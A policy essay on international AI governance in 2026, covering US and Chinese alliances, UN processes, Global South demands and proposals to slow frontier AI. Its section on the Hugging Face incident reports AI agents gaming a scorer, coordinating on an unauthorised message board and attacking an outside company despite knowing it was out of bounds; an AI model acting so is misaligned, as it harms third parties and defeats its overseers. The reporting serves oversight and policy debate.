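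Pax Silica covers the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips. The founders were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). India joined in February 2026 and the Philippines in April. Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands were among the new signatories in June, as IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reported.

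About 270 American diplomatic posts are to offer members a "concierge" service that speeds up purchases of the latest AI hardware. The Straits Times' *American diplomats to ramp up efforts to help sell AI in Asia* also describes a fund of up to $200 million for affordable smartphones, meant to displace the Chinese brands that hold about 60 per cent of the market in Southeast Asia and India. The money depends on Congress. At the June summit, Helberg promised $50 million for PaxPass, a system for moving trusted cargo through Panama faster, and a training scheme with Stanford University, according to Asianet Newsable's *Pax Silica Summit*.

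The Philippines is to host a 4,000-acre industrial zone, a plan that raised fears that Manila could lose jurisdiction over the site. Helberg responded to those fears in an interview with Seth (2026), *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub*. Washington thus faces the same suspicion as Beijing, that its partners will become dependent on it, even though it presents its offer as the route to real AI sovereignty.

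Members take on very few obligations in return. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, they use verbs such as "encourage", "seek" and "intend", and promise complementary action against unfair trade practices "as appropriate". Kyle Chan of Brookings told CNA in September 2026 that governments were still discussing what participants would have to do. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, acknowledges complaints that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but defends it. Most Southeast Asian governments have not joined. The Asia Society observes that Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia instead signed binding trade deals with Washington, which at least specify what they will get.

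In November 2026 ten members went a little further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which sets out a common understanding of the technologies they should protect. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists five proposed working groups, including one on security and resilience. The signatories are the same ten members that News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026) counted in February. None of the members that joined later signed, but the signing took place at a "Founders Retreat", so this may reflect who was invited more than any reluctance.

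A separate statement, signed by thirty-five countries in June 2026, comes closest to an American proposal on the speed of development, and it favours going faster. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. In the text itself, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories only "express our desire" for an approach that promotes entrepreneurship. The statement would not legally prevent any of them from accepting a slowdown later, but Washington would find it awkward to ask for restraint from countries it had recruited with a promise of growth.

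AI SPARK is a narrower offer for Southeast Asian governments that want to use American AI in public services. Like China's training places and weather systems, it gives the recipient practical help and establishes the donor's technology.

### The White House Accord

At home, the administration's main response to the dangers of frontier AI is a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump and six technology executives signed it on 29 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models agrees to four layers of control:

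1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking by the model.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
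4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and included Amodei, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. These companies include the best-known American AI developers and the main chip supplier. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon run much of the cloud computing that AI developers rent.

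The accord creates no legal duty, regulator or other means of enforcement. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, notes that it also lacks a common auditor and a single testing method. Presumably each company will choose and pay its own auditor. The auditor reports to the company's board committee, and the text names no public body that must see the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* quotes him praising the industry's "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

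A public promise still has some value because a company that skips its audit will have to explain why. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord acknowledges that lawmakers might later turn its measures into law, and Trump has said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. Compared with the voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, the accord is more specific about who inside and outside a company should check its work. But unlike the accord, the Seoul commitments included Chinese developers and the idea of a threshold beyond which a company would not release a model.

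The accord's outside audits are one part of pacing, but it does not require companies to wait for them. A company could keep training a more powerful model while its auditor was still working, or even after the auditor had found the controls inadequate, since the accord sets no deadline for fixing them.

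## What Global South countries ask for, and the United Nations process

China and the United States both present their offers as what developing countries need. Developing countries have published their own demands, which overlap with both offers. They want a say in the rules for AI, and more AI on better terms. These demands have very little to do with how fast frontier models improve.

### The demands

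The most detailed list of requests is the statement on AI governance that BRICS leaders signed in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. BRICS includes China and Russia as well as Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, so the statement doesn't reflect only what poorer countries want. But Brazil chaired the group that year, and President Lula da Silva presented the text in terms Beijing might not have chosen. D'Auria quotes his warning against AI as a "tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires" in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*. When India hosted the next summit in September 2026, the leaders committed to carrying out the Rio statement, according to Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026).

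The leaders ask to take part wherever governments write AI rules. They want the UN at the centre because every country belongs to it, and they object to technical standards that keep smaller companies and developing economies out of markets. The Group of 77, a UN bloc of more than 130 developing countries that usually speaks jointly with China, holds the same position. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the bloc in August 2025, called full inclusion of developing countries "key", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The American think tank CFR says the UN appeals to these countries because many of them have found it painful to correct unfair arrangements after the fact, and fear depending on technology and rules they did not help develop.

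On compute, the BRICS statement asks for access to AI technology and "critical components", and for fewer obstacles to financing. The most important components are advanced chips, which few developing countries can afford in quantity and which the US government can withhold.

Training comes up in almost every text, usually under the UN's term "capacity-building", and it covers more than courses for engineers. In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), writing from Southeast Asia, list regulators, judges, auditors and procurement officials among the people their region lacks. They argue that a regulator who cannot evaluate a frontier model cannot enforce a rule about it, so a worldwide safety standard could not be enforced in much of the world.

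Global South countries ask for multilingual training data and for local developers who can use it. Models learn mainly from text in a few widely used languages and tend to work less well in others. BRICS science academies discussed multilingual models and shared computing infrastructure when they met in June 2026, according to New Kerala's *INSA convenes BRICS Science Academies Forum on AI for sustainable development* (2026).

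Technology transfer is the vaguest demand and probably the hardest to satisfy. The BRICS leaders want a balance between intellectual property and the "international transfer of technology", and they encourage open-source development. Developing countries have made similar requests in climate and medicine negotiations for decades, with modest results. Releasing a model's weights transfers part of the technology immediately, but the developer keeps the training data and the engineers' know-how.

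The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which the Union's Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, addresses many of the same issues. Minimising risks is one of its five focus areas, alongside benefits, capabilities, investment and cooperation.

### One passage on frontier AI and no call to slow down

The 2025 BRICS statement has a short passage near the end on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Under a heading about prudence, the leaders ask for ethical research and responsible deployment "with a view to helping accelerate economic growth". They warn that a few actors could control AGI and everyone else would depend on them. They support human oversight and mention long-term risks elsewhere, but do not describe how a system might escape control.

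BRICS leaders adopted the follow-up, the New Delhi Declaration, on 12 September 2026. Amodei's essay calling for slower development came out the same weekend, according to the dates in the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The passages on AI that Mint and The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) quote cover wider access, energy efficiency, growth and "mitigating potential risks", but not AGI or the pace of development. The UN's summaries of the Group of 77's statements from August 2025 and February 2026 don't mention AGI or pace either. Of these four texts, one discusses frontier AI as a subject and none contains a call for slower development.

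The UN's own consultations gave a similar result. More than 1,500 organisations and individuals sent written submissions before the Geneva meeting of July 2026. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). This is only rough evidence about the Global South, because the governments included rich ones. Bąk and colleagues write that policymakers in their own region are struggling to keep up with foreign technology and have hardly begun to discuss catastrophic risk.

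Several large developing countries have already accepted the idea behind a capability limit when others proposed it. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) all signed the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement on thresholds for severe risk, which China did not sign. These governments most likely leave limits out of their own lists because they have more pressing problems, not because they oppose them.

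### How many countries are left out

The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI produced the figure usually cited for countries' exclusion from AI governance. In September 2024, it found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Only seven countries, all wealthy, belonged to all seven.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count since. A new count would surely be lower if it included the New Delhi summit declaration or WAICO, and every UN member can now attend the Global Dialogue. But signing a declaration with so little substance as New Delhi's gives a country little influence.

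Counting memberships also leaves out companies, where most decisions are made. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, mostly voluntary and concentrated at company level. A country could join every intergovernmental body on the list and still have no influence over what AI labs in San Francisco or Hangzhou train.

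On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for anyone who was not a US national. The order lasted about eighteen days, according to AI Central's *Tug-of-War*. Governments and companies that had built services on those models had no vote on the decision and nobody to appeal to. For a minister deciding whether to rely on foreign AI, the suspension is probably a better argument for technological independence than anything in the BRICS statement.

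### From consensus to a recorded vote

In March 2024, the United States led a General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI for development, and in July China led one on AI capacity-building. Each country supported the other's resolution. Both resolutions are non-binding recommendations, but they showed that the two governments could agree on general principles at the UN.

In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital cooperation in which they decided to create two permanent bodies. The General Assembly settled the details in resolution 79/325, adopted on 26 August 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*). One body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The other is the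 Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other groups.

| Assembly decision | Result | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Adopted without a vote | Led the text |
| AI capacity-building, July 2024 | Adopted without a vote | Supported China's text |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Adopted by consensus | Did not ask for a vote |
| Appointment of the panel, February 2026 | 117 in favour, 2 against, 2 abstentions | Voted against |

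The third row is a little surprising because the Trump administration, which had just published its Action Plan, could have forced a vote on resolution 79/325 and opposed it, but let it pass. That same morning, the United States forced a vote on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of post-Soviet states and was the only country to vote against it.

Six months later it objected. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and asked for a recorded vote on the experts, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it suspected a conflict of interest in the Russian nominee. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour,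 as did Russia and China, according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. (Another 72 members cast no vote. Absences are common in the Assembly and most of these probably mean nothing.)

Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. China's representative urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". This was an attempt to steer a scientific body towards the subject on which China has the most to offer, though most developing countries would have asked for the same.

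### What the panel has produced

The panel assesses evidence and has no power to regulate, as UN India's *AI explained* points out. It published a 59-page preliminary report on 1 July 2026. One main finding is that countries will not share AI's benefits fairly unless governments invest in infrastructure, skills and cooperation, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. Another is that safeguards are not keeping pace with the technology, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The panel also warned that nobody has robust ways to evaluate autonomous AI agents.

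That combination lets both sides of the argument about priorities cite the report, whether they are a health minister asking for data centres or a safety researcher asking for restraint. It does not settle how much of one to give up for the other, and a panel of experts from every region may never agree on that.

*From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (de Mooij, 2026) reports that the panel went further into frontier risk in September, when it published a brief on how AI agents built by OpenAI had left their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the model library Hugging Face. Governments with no AI evaluators of their own have few other accounts of such incidents that come from neither a company nor a rival power. Shared facts will not produce an agreement, but it is hard to see how 193 governments could discuss one sensibly without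 them.

### What the Geneva meeting produced

The Global Dialogue, which first met on 6 and 7 July 2026, has addressed the complaint about exclusion, at least on participation. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) notes that more than half of the written suggestions submitted beforehand came from Asia and Africa.

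The United States did not attend. Trump administration officials and the heads of the leading American laboratories also missed the AI for Good summit in the same city that week, and a large Chinese delegation took advantage of their absence. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* describes how, in a room one floor below the main stage, Chinese officials and executives pitched open-source AI to ministers from countries including Pakistan and Zambia.

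The Dialogue's written result is an 18-page summary by the two chairs, which they released on 8 September. They found convergence on four points, listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh the risks and build real capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine who can develop and govern AI.
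- Developers and governments must respect human rights, and especially protect children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few governments would disagree with any of these, apart from the American objection to the UN's role. None of the four concerns the speed of development or a capability that developers should not build, although Secretary-General Guterres had put "red lines" among his four priorities for the meeting. Several leaders, including Ireland's president, had also warned that companies were moving towards recursive self-improvement, according to G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, but this did not become a point of convergence either.

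One explanation is the format. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (de Mooij, 2026) argues that including everyone gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes agreement on substance harder. Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, are more critical. They think the meeting started from the assumption that more access to AI is always good, and so did not address who profits from spreading a risky technology or whether it helps development. They also note that the meeting largely ignored warfare and domestic surveillance. Many developing-country governments share this assumption about access, so the criticism applies to their demands too.

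Costa Rica made the most practical proposal in Geneva. According to Chatham House, it proposed that interested countries agree by 2027 on common terms, comparable risk classes and compatible ways of reporting incidents. Governments will struggle to warn each other about serious incidents if they cannot agree on what counts as one.

The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The General Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as its chairs in October, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. De Mooij expects them to work towards common understandings on priority areas, which is more than the first Dialogue's chairs had to do. A new Secretary-General will be in office by then and, Chatham House notes, could neglect the Dialogue but not abolish it, because the Assembly created it.

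### Frontier risk at the General Assembly and Security Council

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's opening debate in September 2026, up from five four years earlier. Equitable access, control and accountability were prominent themes in the 2026 speeches that mentioned AI.

The Security Council meeting on 23 September was more important for a slowdown. France, which held the presidency, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Geneva summary had left this subject out. However, a European government put it on the Council's agenda, and the permanent members control the Council. Kratsios warned at the meeting that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Because the United States has a veto, the Council will not adopt a limit that Washington opposes.

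### The choices of individual countries

India, Brazil, Indonesia and the UAE belong to BRICS and so share its 2025 demands, but they have since taken different approaches. Kazakhstan, which is not a BRICS member, was the only country in both WAICO and Pax Silica as of August 2026, according to AI Central.

| Country | WAICO | Pax Silica | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | No | Joined February 2026 | Hosted the 2026 AI summit and BRICS summit |
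| Brazil | Founding member | No | Runs joint AI research with Latin American and African partners |
| Indonesia | Founding member | No | Binding trade deal with Washington |
| UAE | No | Joined early 2026 | Plans a very large AI campus with American companies |
| Kazakhstan | Founding member | Yes | Its president praised China's leadership in setting up WAICO |

India has perhaps the clearest strategy. Pax Silica suits it because it wants American chips and is a rival of China, with which it has a disputed border. India also wants to lead the developing world, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi said at the BRICS summit that the Global South must move from "rule-taker" to "rule-shaper" (allAfrica, *Liberia*, 2026). Joining WAICO would not have helped India get chips or lead the developing world.

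Brazil emphasizes independence more. Its national AI plan supports 100 collaborative research projects with partners in Latin America and Africa, and Chatham House treats the plan as a model for "compute coalitions", groups of countries that pool computing resources and expertise. WAICO membership fits that policy because it gives Brazil another supplier. Indonesia has hedged more openly. KBC lists it among WAICO's founders, but it also has its trade agreement with the United States.

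Unlike most of the Global South, the UAE has money and energy. Above all, it wants a steady supply of the best chips, which only the United States can provide.

Kenya is harder to assign to the US or Chinese side. It was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes that the United States launched in November 2024, and Brookings lists it with India and Brazil as a partner in talks that France hosted in 2026. Those ties have more to do with testing models and having a say than with buying from one side.

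AI Central reports an American view that the small overlap between Pax Silica and WAICO shows that most Pax Silica countries declined to back China. The overlap is small partly because Pax Silica recruits for a supply chain, and many of its members are rich American allies that were unlikely to join WAICO anyway. India and the UAE are better evidence for the American view, since both would have been natural WAICO members. But membership is a poor guide to whose technology a country uses, as Malaysia's purchases of American technology show.

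### Influence over an agreement between the two powers

An agreement to limit compute would need the cooperation of Global South countries that host large data centres, such as the UAE and Malaysia. If Washington and Beijing capped large training runs only at home, a developer could try to move a run to one of these countries. The hosts could therefore ask for something in return for applying the same cap, but their leverage is limited because whoever supplies their chips could stop supplying them. Most developing countries host too little compute to have even this leverage.

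A larger number of countries could use their position as buyers. Aneja and Gupta suggest that the Dialogue help governments write procurement standards and disclosure rules. If India, Brazil and Indonesia bought only models that had passed an outside test, US and Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to wait for the results. This would be a mild form of pacing that would not need permission from either the US or China.

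But buyers tend to reward whoever delivers first. AI Central reports that when the June order cut off Anthropic's best models, Chinese models' share of use among American firms on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, rose to over 30 per cent in a typical week, from about 11 per cent before February. Ministries with small budgets are unlikely to be more patient. A country that bargains with both suppliers gets better terms by making them compete harder, which works against a slowdown.

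The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for using the UN. Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons, sponsored the 1961 General Assembly resolution that called for a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union later drafted most of the text, and the other states obtained promises of peaceful nuclear technology and of negotiations on disarmament. Many developing countries still resent that the nuclear powers then kept their weapons.

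Developing countries could face a similar bargain over AI. Washington and Beijing both want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals, and the simplest way to do that is to restrict open-weight releases. Developing countries would then lose their cheapest source of AI while the two leaders kept developing their own. A slowdown at the frontier could harm them much less, since they could keep using existing models and would have more time to train regulators. They would have good reason to support a slowdown that guaranteed them access to tested models and some compute, but they have not yet proposed one.

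Developing countries also cannot start the process on their own. The Associated Press reported in September that hopes for any global approach depend on cooperation between the United States and China. Once the two powers want an agreement, developing countries can affect what concessions it requires and how widely it applies, and countries that host large data centres could provide a way around it if they felt ignored.

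## What a slowdown would involve

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to stop training their most advanced systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* notes that Elon Musk signed the letter and later founded the AI company xAI.

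By September 2026 Musk and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all spoken in favour of some kind of slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He writes that the models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. His view changed because, in 2026, AI began to speed up AI research and a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

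### AI research done by AI

Recursive self-improvement ranges from a programmer writing code with a model's help to a model building its successor with no human involvement. Leading developers are somewhere in between. Anthropic's model, Claude, writes more than 80 per cent of the code that goes into the company's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary that quotes Amodei at length. Amodei says that no current model can build its successor on its own, but that one may soon be able to.

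Anthropic set out its evidence in a report on 4 June 2026. *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, treats the report as that month's most important news about the company. According to Fudan University's summary of the main trend, models could reliably handle tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and that length then doubled roughly every four months until it reached 12 hours.

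Faster coding does not translate directly into faster progress, since a researcher who writes an experiment in an hour may still wait a week for the chips to run it. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find good evidence that AI research is on its way to full automation. They are much less sure how far automation would accelerate AI's capabilities, or how dangerous that would be. (Fist and Khan work at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that generally favours faster innovation.)

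### The Hugging Face incident

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a string of data as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The evaluator METR later sent three investigators to the company, and they reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

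Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given them started looking for ways to cheat. They noticed one another's activity in a repository they all used to install software, and turned the repository into a message board. Within five days, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to forge the proof, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. So they organised joint projects to fool the scorer, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Agents took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

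The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact their report. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The exact counts may therefore be wrong, but the messages leave little doubt about the main events.

People disagree about what the incident means. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun argues that such episodes mostly reflect engineering failures, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). One of the investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last. LeCun's explanation accounts for much of the incident, since the shared repository and the impossible tasks were both human mistakes, but it does not explain why hundreds of agents carried on after noting that the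 attack was out of bounds. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar motives could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He bases this forecast on nothing more exact than the recent speed of progress.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company paused its own training after the break-in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also quotes him saying "we may have to pace" development to give society time to harden its defences.

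### The employees' letter

The mildest of the 2026 proposals, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack. In it, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) stresses that these tools are for use only if a slowdown becomes necessary. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures the day after publication and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the text (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

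The signatories want someone to create a way to slow AI development, but they leave open whether anyone should use it. Even a person who thinks a slowdown will probably never be needed could sign without contradiction, which helps explain why so many people did.

Fist and colleagues suggest how a government might slow the riskiest AI research. It would first define the point at which automated AI research becomes likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed that point, the government would give it incentives to move staff and chips from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing models. Model training would continue. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the harm that badly designed regulation could do.

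### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's essay of 12 September goes further because he commits his own company to something. His plan has three steps, and companies and governments need not take them strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where antitrust law stands in the way.
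3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The third step matters most for an international slowdown and is the least developed. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes Amodei's central condition that any slowdown among American companies should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes. Amodei writes that if Chinese projects pulled ahead, they would run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid or, if they escaped those risks, could dominate democracies militarily. Besides chip controls, he would protect the lead by withholding chipmaking equipment, stopping unauthorised distillation and tightening security at AI companies.

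Amodei also accepts that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). But he names no limit that both countries would observe and no date for agreeing on one. Shultz writes that when CBS News asked Amodei about treaties, the only one he thought the two countries could probably sign was a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

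Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but finds the rest of Amodei's argument vague. A country may lead in benchmark scores, cyber defence, robotics or factories, and Amodei does not say which of these leads would set the limit. Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, and so provoke the conflict the lead was meant to deter. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it in second place permanently. Amodei's third step gives China no way out of second place.

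### Embedded evaluators

Companies have begun to carry out the first step, which is to embed outside evaluators. Most outside evaluators used to see a model only when it was finished or nearly finished. Embedded evaluators would also see the training process, where a company's shortcuts are easier to spot. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some regulators station inside banks, and considers them the key to verifying any promise to go slower. OpenAI soon made a similar commitment to embed evaluators.

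Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that bank supervision works because a government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, he expects evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the fraudulent energy company Enron. He also expects that evaluators who work beside Anthropic's engineers for a fraction of their pay will eventually apply for jobs there.

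METR's Hugging Face report gives some evidence both for and against the independence of invited evaluators. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, although they used about $400,000 in free computing credits, and they published findings that embarrassed the company. But they acknowledge that they knew they might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Even honest evaluators have a reason to stay on good terms with developers if they can't get access without an invitation.

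Evaluators have also received less access than was promised. Mowshowitz, who calls the original commitment excellent, wrote in December as thezvi that companies were withholding full employee-like access to protect their intellectual property. By then Amodei was asking for a law requiring every frontier company to admit evaluators, which addresses part of Karpf's objection. It would still matter a great deal who chose and paid the evaluators.

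### Five principles for a law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes American legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* goes through its five principles:

1. Companies assess a frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training it or using it internally, and they report serious incidents.
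2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A company that has trained a much more capable model waits 60 to 90 days before using it to develop further frontier models. An agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
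5. Regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain levels of capability unless safety has improved to match.

Amodei compares the wait to the control rod in a nuclear reactor. If a company produced a much better model every six months, its researchers would have to use the previous model for the first third or half of each interval, which is a modest handicap. If automation cut the interval to two months, the newest model could never help to build its immediate successor. However fast AI research became, one major model could help to build the next only about four to six times a year. The rule therefore slows research little now but would slow it much more if self-improvement takes off. A company could try to evade the rule by improving its models in many steps, each too small to trigger the wait, so the rule's effectiveness depends heavily on how a law defines "much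 more capable".

The fifth principle could be the strictest. A company that couldn't show matching progress on safety would have to stop. This amounts to a pause for one company at a time, though Amodei calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". He leaves the thresholds to a qualified agency and suggests no figures.

These duties would apply only to frontier companies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic had proposed in June to define these as developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An American law would not bind Chinese companies in China, so the five principles put the second of Amodei's steps into practice but do not advance the third.

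Anthropic has started some of this on its own. It delayed the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work. It also waits 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier for research on later models. Amodei calls these measures experiments and does not promise to make them permanent. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one he wants Congress to impose.

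### A treaty to halt development

In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. These standards would make testing safer without limiting what companies train. Earlier proposals would put the most advanced AI development under international control. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes plans under which only a single joint laboratory could build models above 10²³ FLOP in one version and 10²⁴ in another.

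The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, wants a halt. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

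The ban's compute threshold is a tenth of the one for Anthropic's proposed duties, so it would rule out every model those duties are meant to regulate. It is also lower than the compute used to train some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using such models, but the fuller version by Scher and colleagues would forbid post-training them with more than 10²³ FLOP.

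No one could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and take around a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, a hidden cluster of the permitted size would take about two years to reach the banned level.

The draft also restricts research, its most controversial part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. If that continued, after about two years a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would yield a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁵ today, and eventually ordinary computers would be enough. A limit on compute alone would therefore weaken every year. Scher and colleagues would also forbid the narrow set of studies that lead towards superintelligence, and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands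 of people have the skills for this work.

The halt could last for decades. Conditions for lifting it might include strong controls on misuse, a globally monitored project to continue development carefully, and a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems. There is no political will for the whole agreement, so the proposal includes a gradual route that begins with transparency measures.

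Part of the design may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues explain that a halt should come before anyone trains a model that can substantially automate AI research, because afterwards inspectors would need to control how people run finished models as well as how they train new ones, which would require much more intrusive checks. By late 2026 models were writing most of the code at Anthropic. A halt on MIRI's terms would now have to keep such models from working on better algorithms.

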